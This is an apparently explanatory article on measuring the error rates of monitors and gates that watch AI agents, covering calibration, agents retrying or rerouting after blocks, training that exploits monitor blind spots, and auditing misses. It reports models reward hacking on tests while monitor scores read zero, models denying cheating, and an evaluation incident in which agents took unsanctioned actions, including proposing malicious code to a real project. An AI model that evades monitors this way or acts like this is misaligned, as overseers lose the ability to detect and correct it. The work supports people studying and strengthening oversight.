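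One of their examples has two positions, and a certain action is safe only in position 1. Before the next image arrives, the probability of being in position 1 is between 40% and 60%. The network then gives a reading that it produces 70% to 90% of the time in position 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in position 2. The lowest probability of being in position 1 is now:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

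The highest is 87%. If the shield requires at least 60%, it forbids the action. Using the middle of each range would give a single estimate of 73%, and a shield relying on that would permit the action.

An older method ignores the probabilities and guards against every position that could have produced the reading, however unlikely. Scarbro and Mangal found that this can forbid too many actions to be usable. They report that their own method is safer than existing ones across four test systems, including TaxiNet. The version with a guarantee needs too much computation for the largest systems, and a faster version that samples possible errors doesn't have the same guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, and fog or a damaged camera could easily push them outside.

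### False alarms over a long run

An operator who can't accept interruptions in 63% of safe 100-action episodes can raise the threshold, at the price of more misses. Assume again that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, with a 10% miss rate at a 1% false positive rate, and that the base rate is 1%:

| False positive rate per action | Safe episodes interrupted | Miss rate per action | Episodes in which an unsafe action gets through |
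|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 30% | 26% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 38% | 31% |

To interrupt only one safe episode in 20, the operator has to accept almost four times as many misses as at the 1% setting. These figures may be too pessimistic because they assume that false alarms are independent. An agent often repeats the same harmless command, and a monitor that gives that command the same score each time will raise either no false alarms or many in the same episode.

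Calibrating the threshold on whole episodes takes this into account. Suppose the operator has 199 safe episodes and records only the highest score in each. If the operator sets the threshold just above the tenth highest of these scores, a new safe episode from the same source has at most a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of a false alarm. Ray used the same method to set thresholds for single instructions. The scores within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because each episode contributes only one score.

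Accounting for repeated scores can greatly reduce the miss rate. If each 100-action episode consisted of ten different harmless actions, each repeated ten times with the same score, only ten scores per episode could cause a false alarm. The operator could then keep interruptions at 5% of episodes with a false positive rate of about 0.5% per action. The miss rate would be 15%, compared with about 37% if the operator wrongly assumed 100 independent scores.

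The guarantee fails if new episodes are longer than those used for calibration, since a longer episode has more chances to produce a high score. An operator who doesn't know how long an episode will last could give each step a shrinking share of the total false alarm allowance. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* uses such a schedule for the errors of its safety check, giving step t a share of 6/(π²t²). The shares never add up to more than 1, but step 1 gets 61% of the allowance and step 100 gets 0.006%. With a total allowance of 5%, the monitor in the table would miss 82% of unsafe actions at step 100. This schedule would therefore be a poor choice for an agent that becomes more dangerous late in a task.

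Calibration on unsafe episodes also depends on what the monitor is for. The highest score among the unsafe actions matters if the monitor only has to alert a person to a bad episode, since one flagged action may be enough, but the lowest score matters for a gate, which has to block them all. If an episode has ten unsafe actions and the monitor independently misses each with 10% probability, it would flag at least one in practically every such episode but block all ten in only 35%. Blocking all ten in 90% of these episodes would require a miss rate of about 1% per action. The monitor in the table would then have a false positive rate of nearly 10%, which would interrupt almost every safe episode of 100 actions.

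## What changes when the agent reacts to the monitor?

Most published error rates come from recorded runs, in which a monitor judges actions that an agent has already taken. A live gate also affects what the agent does next. After a block, the agent may give up, ask the user, try the same command again or look for another way to do the job. A recording made without a gate contains none of these reactions.

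### Two systems with one ROC curve

Ray proves that no analysis of such recordings can make up for this. His proof compares two systems, A and B, in which an agent proposes two actions per episode. In both, the first action is unsafe with probability q, and the monitor gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always safe. If the gate blocks the first action, the second is still safe in A but is unsafe with probability p in B.

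Suppose q is 20% and p is 50%. Without a gate, the two systems produce identical recordings, and the monitor has the same ROC curve on both. Now suppose the operator wants no unsafe actions at all. The scores carry no information, so the gate has to block every first action:

- In A, the gate can then allow the second action. It blocks 1 − q = 0.8 safe actions per episode on average.
- In B, the gate has to block the second action too. It blocks (1 − q) + (1 − p) = 1.3 safe actions per episode.

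If an operator used A's rule on B, half of B's episodes would contain an unsafe action, compared with 20% with no gate.

The monitor in this example is useless, but a good monitor can have the same problem. In another of Ray's examples, 40% of first proposals get a high score, and 80% of those are unsafe. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are unsafe. Allowing the first proposal ends the episode, while blocking it leads to a second. The second proposal always gets the same low score, but it is unsafe 60% of the time if the first scored high and 2% of the time if the first scored low.

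| Gate | Episodes with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Blocks high scores, judged on first proposals alone | 12% |
| Blocks high scores, running live | 36% |

Judging by the recordings, blocking high-scoring actions would prevent almost three quarters of the unsafe episodes, but the live gate prevents fewer than one in five. In 24% of episodes, the agent responds to a block with an unsafe action that the monitor gives a low score.

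A gate can do better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked, because only the first score indicates how risky the second proposal is. Ray calculated that to keep unsafe episodes down to 5%, a gate would have to block 0.55 safe proposals per episode if it has memory, 0.86 if it uses only the current score and step, and 1.14 if it uses a single fixed threshold. He invented the probabilities, so the size of these gaps is only illustrative. But if a real agent behaves at all like this, its gate should apply a stricter threshold to a proposal that follows a block.

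### What retries do to the miss rate

The simplest reaction to a block is to try again. Suppose a monitor misses each unsafe action with probability 14.5%, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.145)^k. The table compares this monitor with one that always gives the same result when an action is retried, and with the earlier monitor that misses every database deletion and a random 10% of other unsafe actions.

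| Attempts | Random errors | Same verdict every time | Blind spot for deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 27% | 14.5% | 23% |
| 3 | 37% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 5 | 54% | 14.5% | 44% |
| 10 | 79% | 14.5% | 67% |

If the agent in the worked example tried each of its 1,000 unsafe actions up to five times, about 543 would get through instead of 145. The miss rate per attempt would still be 14.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at that rate would not notice the increase.

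Each retry gives the agent another chance to get an unsafe action past the gate. The operator can partly offset this by reading every attempt twice and blocking it if either reading flags it. The noisy monitor would then miss 2.1% of attempts, and about 10% of unsafe actions would get through within five tries.

Another option is to store the verdict on each blocked action and return it whenever the agent proposes exactly the same action again. The agent would then gain nothing by repeating the action, but false alarms would become permanent. Without stored verdicts, if errors are random and the false positive rate is 1%, a single retry clears 99% of false alarms, which is one reason false alarms often disrupt a coding agent so little.

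Stored verdicts also don't help if the agent changes the action, because the monitor then makes a new judgment. The outcome depends on whether any version of the action falls into a blind spot. One can do so even if the agent isn't trying to get around the gate, as with the direct edits to records in Ji and colleagues' stress test.

A limit on retries helps in both cases. Claude Code's auto mode stops after three blocks in a row, which would keep the noisy monitor's figure at 37% if the agent made its attempts one after another.

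### A live agent with and without a gate

Ray also ran a real agent with a gate in place. The agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, working through AgentDojo tasks in which planted text tried to hijack it. Before each tool call, a second model scored the call, and the gate dropped it if the score reached the threshold. Ray tested two gates and ran 949 episodes under each condition:

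| | No gate | Lighter gate (7B monitor) | Heavier gate (3B monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0 | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The heavier gate's effect on attacks was far too large to be due to chance, but the lighter gate's effect was not statistically significant once Ray accounted for differences between the four groups of tasks.

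The results varied between groups in ways the averages don't show. In the largest group, 560 episodes of office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the heavier gate had no successful attacks to prevent. It still blocked 85% of the calls there and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the other three groups, which had 389 episodes in total, it cut successful attacks from 45 to 4.

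A gate that blocks this many calls would stop many attacks even if it blocked at random. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, random blocking at the same rates would have left about 14 successful attacks. The gate left 4, so it could probably pick out dangerous calls to some extent, but much of the reduction came from blocking so many calls.

Offline accuracy predicted these results poorly. When Ray tested the monitors on InjecAgent's recorded instructions, the heavier gate's monitor had an AUC of 0.86, the lighter gate's had 0.90 and Gemma-2-9B had 0.92. Yet when he put Gemma in a live gate, none of three thresholds significantly reduced successful attacks in either of two groups of tasks. At the lowest threshold, the gate blocked 35% of calls in the banking tasks, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes, and completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%.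 A lower threshold might have worked better, so this doesn't show that Gemma is the worst monitor of the three.

To see whether a gate can also cause attacks to succeed, Ray reran the 389 episodes from the three vulnerable groups and paired each gated episode with an ungated one that had the same task and attack. In the pairs for the heavier gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the counts were 29 and 22.

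Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking a call can lead the agent to carry out an attack another way. That is plausible, but some of these attacks may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between his two sets of runs. In the first set, the lighter gate blocked nothing in the travel tasks, yet successful attacks still rose from 8 to 9. Pairing two ungated runs in the same way would show how many attacks succeed in only one run even without blocking.

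### A blocker that took over from a person

So far the agent has reacted only within an episode. If developers also train it while the gate is running, the monitor's misses can change how it behaves from then on.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied this with agents that learned to play Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", a bad outcome the researchers had defined for each game. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The agent received a penalty whenever it attempted a blocked action.

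| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the learned blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocker succeeded in Pong and Space Invaders partly because Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes in those two games that were easy to recognize.

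In Road Runner, the catastrophes were more varied, and some of them increased the agent's score. An agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level and earn more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker seemed to work at first, with few deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that looked different from the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. A test that ended after 10 million frames would not have revealed this failure.

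Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. Average deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Pong agent never fully learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and it still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes after mastering the game. The attempts became rarer when the researchers stopped its training and disappeared when they also made it always pick its preferred action. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting the penalty because it received one so rarely. An operator who saw almost no blocks and removed the blocker would have allowed the catastrophes to happen.

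### Training on a reward with random errors

More recent work on this problem comes from training language models in mathematics and programming. An automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the kinds of answers it accepts more likely. Papers in this field call a wrongly accepted answer a false positive. For a safety monitor, this error corresponds to a miss, and wrongly rejecting an answer corresponds to a false alarm.

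Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the checker's errors are random. Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Correct answers then earn 1 minus the false alarm rate on average, and wrong answers earn the miss rate. The difference is:

J = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

This equals recall minus the false positive rate, which is the height of the monitor's operating point above the diagonal of the ROC plot. In the usual training method, the model answers the same question several times, and answers with above-average rewards become more likely. If p is the share of wrong answers, then in Rad and colleagues' model:

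rate of change of p = −η × J × p² × (1 − p)² / σ

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the direction of learning depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear over time. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones.

The monitor in the original worked example has a J of 0.89. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, auto mode's overall error rates of 81% and 20% give a J of about −0.01. If those errors were random, an agent trained on auto mode's verdicts would learn almost nothing about staying within its limits.

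Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with artificial random errors, and learning did reverse at about J = 0. Their theory also predicts that when J is positive, noise slows learning without changing the final result. In practice, training budgets are limited, so noise can lower the final result too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 without noise.

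Some models tolerate far more noise than others. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey describes, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the rewards still had a J of 0.4.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The one that uses both rates amounts to replacing each reward with:

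(reward − miss rate) / J

Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But dividing by J magnifies the remaining noise when J is small. Their second correction needs only the false alarm rate, which a developer can estimate by having another checker review some of the rejected answers. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points. The second correction failed when the checker's errors correlated with the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

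### When the agent can learn the blind spot

Both corrections assume that a checker is equally likely to miss any wrong answer. If the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, training can make that kind more common.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi tested this by planting errors in the checker for a simple task. A model trained with an accurate checker got 85.6% of problems right on its first attempt. When the checker accepted every answer with a certain feature, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different feature, it stalled at 64.3%. A third planted error worked only half the time, and the model didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward it brought. They conclude that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts these outcomes well.

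Even a blind spot that brings no extra reward can come to dominate. Return to the monitor that misses every database deletion, which make up 50 of the 1,000 unsafe actions. Suppose training removes 90% of the other unsafe actions because the monitor usually catches them, but leaves the deletions alone:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deletions proposed | 50 | 50 |
| Other unsafe actions proposed | 950 | 95 |
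| Missed | 145 | about 60 |
| Miss rate | 14.5% | 41% |
| Unsafe actions flagged | 855 | about 86 |

The agent has become safer, since fewer unsafe actions get through. But the monitor's miss rate has nearly tripled even though the monitor hasn't changed, so a miss rate measured before training would be far too low. If deletions also helped the agent finish its tasks, training could make them more common while the number of flags kept falling.

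Checkers can also do worse on the output of more capable models. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the answers came from stronger models. The test compared different models rather than following one through training, so it is still unclear how much a monitor's miss rate would rise over a single training run.

Using a more trustworthy checker part of the time helps, but it may need to be used often. In the experiments with planted errors, using an accurate checker on every tenth training step meant that training was delayed instead of stalling. Preventing collapse required an accurate check on every second step. Retraining the checker on its own misses has also worked. In one case it prevented all eight collapses that the errors had caused, but a new search still found inputs that the retrained checkers wrongly accepted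 9% to 31% of the time.

These findings may not all carry over to safety monitors. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which the checker judged an agent's work with tools.

### What a low score means after training

Developers sometimes train a model against a monitor by subtracting the monitor's suspicion score from the reward. If the score then falls, either the model has stopped misbehaving or the monitor no longer detects the misbehavior.

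Zhou and Tao (2026) showed in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that the same low monitor score can accompany both mild and severe misbehavior. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing code that passed this test without solving the problem. They used hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, to measure how often programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

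They tried three monitors. Two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, and the third was a probe that read the model's internal activations. All three had passed the same offline check before training. Each monitor had three training runs, which differed only in their random starting point:

| Monitor | AUC before training | Typical score after training | Cheating in the three runs |
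|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment, five readings | 0.75 | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early commitment, one reading | 0.73 | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |
| Activation probe | 0.78 | Almost 0 | 95%, 96%, 97% |

In a single run without a monitor, the model cheated 98% of the time. For the two early-commitment monitors, the median score was zero in all six runs, although cheating ranged from 9% to 94%. The mean score was no better a guide to the amount of cheating, since the run with the most cheating under the one-reading monitor had the lowest mean.

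The probe failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training it read a later point in the text, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. The low score therefore couldn't show that the model had learned anything. A developer could catch this kind of failure before training starts by checking that the monitor still gives high scores to known bad examples in the live system.

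The early-commitment scores were also easy to lower. The penalty compared each answer with other answers to the same problem, so the model always gained by scoring below its own average. The experiment shows that a zero score is compatible with very different amounts of cheating, and only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. It does not show how often each outcome occurs, because cheating is common in the training settings used and there were only three runs per monitor.

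## How should misses be counted and reported?

Operators of live agents rarely have hidden tests like Zhou and Tao's, so people have to check the actions the monitor let through for unsafe ones.

### Why reviewing the alarms is not enough

In the worked example, the monitor flags 1,890 of 100,000 actions. Suppose reviewers examine all of these and find 900 unsafe actions and 990 safe ones. They now know the precision, 48%, but not the miss rate. The flagged actions would be the same whether the monitor missed 10 unsafe actions (a miss rate of 1%) or 8,100 (90%).

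A random audit of 1,000 of the 98,110 unflagged actions would find one of the 100 misses on average, but it would find none 36% of the time, since (1 − 100/98,110)^1,000 = 0.36.

An audit that finds no misses still puts an upper limit on how many there are. If a share p of the unflagged actions is unsafe, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, or 294 of the 98,110 unflagged actions. If the monitor caught 900 unsafe actions, 294 misses would be a miss rate of about 25%.

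The limit is even weaker when unsafe actions are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches 90 unsafe actions and misses 10. The same clean audit of 1,000 would be consistent with up to about 297 misses, a miss rate of 77%.

The estimate becomes more precise as the audit grows, but slowly. If reviewers check 10,000 unflagged actions and find 10 unsafe ones, the best estimate is 98 misses in total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47 to 180. That interval corresponds to a miss rate between 5% and 17%. At one minute per action, this audit would take one person about four weeks.

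The sample should come from the agent's own log, because the monitor's log leaves out actions that never reached the monitor. In Ji and colleagues' stress test of auto mode, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions never reached the classifier, so an audit of its approvals would have missed them all.

### Sampling by score and by type of action

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating on unflagged actions with high scores. Assume again that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal spread. The 9,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores then contain 90 of the 100 misses, and the remaining 89,110 contain the other 10.

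Suppose reviewers check 500 actions from each group. They would find about five misses in the first group, each representing 9,000 / 500 = 18 misses. Each miss found in the second group would represent 89,110 / 500, or about 178. Weighting the misses this way gives the right total on average, even though the sample overrepresents high-scoring actions. The estimate is as precise as one from a random audit of about 2,900 actions.

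The low-scoring group should be sampled too, even though reviewers will probably find nothing there, because a blind spot often consists of actions with very low scores. If the monitor gives all 50 unsafe database deletions a score near zero, an audit of high-scoring actions alone would miss every one. Even a sample of 500 actions from the low-scoring group has about a 76% chance of including none of the deletions.

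Sorting by type of action works much better here. If the agent makes 150 deletions, 50 of them unsafe, reviewers can check all 150 with less effort than a small random audit would take. Reviewers can sort by tool or by the kind of data affected without suspecting a blind spot in advance, but this only helps if the sorting separates out the actions that the monitor misses.

### Correcting for partial review

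When reviewers have checked all of the alarms but only some of the other actions, pooling every reviewed case gives badly wrong answers. Doctors have the same problem because patients who test positive usually get a more thorough examination than patients who test negative. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for it.

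Their method estimates the share of unsafe cases separately for flagged and unflagged actions, then applies each share to all of the actions in that group:

| | Reviewed | Found unsafe | All actions | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,890 | 900 | 1,890 | 900 |
| Unflagged | 10,000 | 10 | 98,110 | 98 |

Pooling the reviewed cases gives a miss rate of 1.1% (10 / 910), but the corrected rate is 9.8% (98 / 998). The pooled false positive rate is too high, at 9.0% instead of 1.0%, because the reviewed cases include every false alarm but only about a tenth of the correctly allowed actions.

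The correction assumes that, within each group, reviewers are no more likely to check unsafe actions than safe ones. A random sample meets this assumption, but a set of user complaints doesn't. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 unflagged actions that users complained about and find that 20 are unsafe. Treating these actions as a random sample would give an estimate of 1,962 misses and a miss rate of 69%. Complaints are useful for discovering kinds of misses, but not for estimating the miss rate.

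### Checking all 122 runs after one alert

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to look for misses after an incident in July 2026. It was testing the hacking skills of seven models on simulated networks, and the models also had access to the real internet. On July 28, its security staff got an alert that one test system was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alert led them to a run in which an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

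AISI reviewed all 122 runs rather than only that one, using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, the earliest dating from July 25. The alert had come from general network monitoring, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The other five models had none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind. The 19 actions are therefore weaker evidence of how often this behavior occurs than 19 separate incidents would be. AISI cautions that it can't yet estimate how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

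A broad review can also miss unsafe cases if the people and programs carrying it out fail to recognize them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. If such a scan found nothing and never missed a case, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 3 in 40,000. If it missed half of all cases, the limit would double to 6 in 40,000. One way to measure the share missed is to mix known unsafe cases into the material and count how many the reviewers recognize.

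AISI did something similar in an earlier project on cheating, in which a model breaks the rules of a test to get the answer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an automated monitor that labels each run. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its miss rate on cases that people had found by hand. AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

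With both error rates, an evaluator can go further and estimate the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the worked example this gives (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1%, which is correct. But when unsafe actions are rare, the result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the evaluator thought that rate was 1.5%, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. The cases people find by hand may also be easier to detect than the rest, which would make the recall figure too high.

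Asking the agent what it did is an easier check, but an unreliable one. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating either.

### How precise is a measured miss rate?

Auto mode missed nine of Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, which is where the 17% figure comes from. A common way to calculate a confidence interval for such a share is the Wilson formula. If p is the measured share and n is the number of cases, the interval is:

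(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 9/52 this becomes (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or about 9% to 30%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 7% to 28% here. It fails when the monitor misses nothing, because it then gives an interval from 0% to 0% however small the test is.

Only the unsafe cases in a test help to measure the miss rate. A test set with 100,000 safe actions and 50 unsafe ones measures the false positive rate very precisely and the miss rate very roughly:

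| Unsafe cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8% to 12% |

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If 200 unsafe cases consist of 20 commands, each repeated ten times, they may contain little more information than 20 cases. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related cases. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) did this for a monitor with an AUC of 0.853, and the interval widened from 0.80–0.90 to 0.77–0.92.

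The threshold adds uncertainty too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well models detect an agent that is secretly working on a second task. For each pair of agent and monitor, it set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs without a second task. With 120 such runs, about six determine the threshold, so a different 120 could give a different threshold.

METR accounted for uncertainty in the threshold by repeatedly resampling its runs and recalculating the threshold each time. The widest intervals for the share of runs in which the agent succeeded undetected were about 50 percentage points wide, compared with at most about 10 points when METR kept the threshold fixed. An interval that treats the threshold as fixed is correct for a gate that will keep that exact threshold, but it is too narrow for a claim about how well the monitor does at a 5% false positive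 rate.

### Wrong labels in the test set

All of these calculations assume that the labels are right. Suppose a monitor really has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, but 10% of the test cases labeled unsafe are harmless. The monitor correctly leaves 99% of these alone, and the test counts each one as a miss:

measured miss rate = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 99% = 18.9%

Wrong labels among the safe cases have the opposite problem. If 1% of the cases labeled safe are really unsafe, the monitor correctly flags 90% of them, and the test counts these as false alarms:

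measured false positive rate = 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90% = 1.89%

The measured rates are nearly double the true ones in both cases. Label errors of 10% are plausible, since the person who checked 50 labels in Ji and colleagues' stress test disagreed with six (12%).

Labeling errors can distort the miss rate much more in natural traffic. If a labeler randomly mislabels 1% of the 100,000 actions in the worked example, 990 safe actions are labeled unsafe, along with 990 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. Half of the actions labeled unsafe are then safe, and the measured miss rate is about 55%. A second review of those 1,980 actions would remove most of the error. Reviewers should check all of them, not just the apparent misses, because correcting apparent misses alone can only make the monitor look better.

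Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, gave a formula for the effect of random label errors on AUC. Let a be the share of cases labeled unsafe that are really safe, and b the share of cases labeled safe that are really unsafe:

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b) / 2

The formula comes from comparing one case labeled unsafe with one labeled safe. If both labels are right, the probability that the monitor gives the labeled-unsafe case the higher score is the true AUC. If one label is wrong, both cases belong to the same class, and the probability is one half. If both labels are wrong, the order is reversed, and the probability is one minus the true AUC. The formula is the average of these three probabilities, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

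With a at 10% and b at 1%, a monitor with a true AUC of 0.995 would have a measured AUC of 0.940, and a perfect monitor would reach only 0.945. A developer who tried to raise the measured AUC above 0.945 would be fitting the monitor to the errors in the labels. Under the formula, the monitor with the higher true AUC also has the higher measured AUC as long as a and b add up to less than 1, so a test with random label errors can still show which of two monitors is better.

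Errors that the labeler shares with the monitor are more dangerous. Suppose a language model labels the test set for the monitor that misses all 50 database deletions, and it also classifies the deletions as harmless. The test then has 950 cases labeled unsafe, of which the monitor misses 95. The measured miss rate is 10% instead of 14.5%, and the results no longer show the blind spot. A person, or a record of which deletions the user had authorized, would be a safer source of labels for these cases.

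Some disagreements are about what "unsafe" means. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AISI's incident, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

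The same rule makes sense for a monitor's test set. If labelers excused every attack that the agent believed was simulated, letting those attacks through would not count as a miss, and catching them would count as a false alarm. The label should depend on what the action would do and whether anyone had authorized it.

### Which safe cases does the test include?

A test can have perfect labels and still give a misleading AUC if its safe cases are too easy or too hard. Sinha tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on office tasks from AgentDojo. Of the 280 cases, 240 contained planted text meant to hijack the agent and 40 were clean. The agent chose the attacker's action in 141 of the 240 and ignored the planted text in the other 99.

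One of the monitors was a probe of the model's internal activations, which Sinha had trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others:

| What the probe had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unsafe cases from all safe cases | 0.736 |
| Unsafe cases from attacked but safe cases | 0.629 |
| Attacked but safe cases from clean cases | 1.000 |

The probe had mostly learned to detect attacks, and was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the agent would comply with them. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it raised an alarm before the tool call in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 attacked but safe cases and in 18 of the 40 clean cases.

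The AUC of 0.736 is an average of the probe's AUCs against the two groups of safe cases, weighted by group size, so it depends on the mix of cases. The probe's AUC was 0.629 against the 99 attacked but safe cases, which implies an AUC of almost exactly 1 against the 40 clean cases, since (99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1) / 139 = 0.736. With 99 clean cases and 40 attacked but safe ones, the same probe would have had an AUC of 0.89.

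A language model judge showed the same pattern. When Sinha asked Qwen to rate the same material, it recognized attacks with an AUC of 0.985 but predicted its own compliance with an AUC of only 0.615. A developer who tested only whether this judge could tell attacked cases from clean ones would have thought it nearly perfect.

The problem affects training too. Sinha retrained the probe on attacked cases alone, using only the steps before the tool call. Its AUC for predicting compliance rose from 0.67 to 0.76, and a different kind of probe reached 0.85. A simple classifier that read only the visible text did equally well, so the choice of training data mattered more than access to the model's internals.

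Other monitors may not make this mistake. On Mistral 7B, a probe that Sinha trained on the same mixed comparison predicted compliance fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84, but tended to score clean cases as more suspicious than attacked but safe ones. All the tests used small models and one benchmark.

An evaluator should report results separately for clean actions and for attacked but safe cases, so that readers can weight the two groups for their own purposes. If attacks are rare, nearly all false alarms will come from clean actions, so the false positive rate on clean actions determines how much work the gate interrupts. The attacked but safe cases show whether the gate can let an agent continue when the agent has correctly ignored an attack. A developer who wants to stop every session that contains planted text may not need to know this.

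### What a report should state

Someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs the following information:

- The operating point. This means the threshold, how the developer chose it, and whether the test data played any part in the choice. AUC alone doesn't determine an operating point.
- Both error rates at that point, with counts and intervals. The counts let readers check the arithmetic, combine results and see how few unsafe cases there were.
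- Coverage, including actions that reached the monitor but got no verdict, because the error rates describe only the actions it judged.
- Results for each class of unsafe action, with the number of cases. A single average can conceal a blind spot, and a class with ten cases and no misses could still have a miss rate of about 26%.
- Label quality, including who labeled the cases, what rule they used and how often a second person disagreed.
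- The base rate in the test and, if known, in real use, so that readers can recalculate precision for their own agent.
- Live reruns of the same tasks with and without the gate, because the agent may react to being blocked. A second set of runs without the gate would show how much the results vary by chance.

Ray proposes a minimum standard that overlaps with this list. Under this standard, a report states the exact policy the gate enforces, the trusted information available to it, and a target pair of error rates instead of AUC alone. The report also states whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it, with paired reruns, and gives the assumptions behind any guaranteed miss rate, such as which population the calibration examples came from.

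This is the strongest existing proposal on how agents react to a gate. But it doesn't explicitly require coverage, results by class or a check of the labels. A developer could satisfy it with a monitor that misses every database deletion, as long as the overall miss rate met the target.

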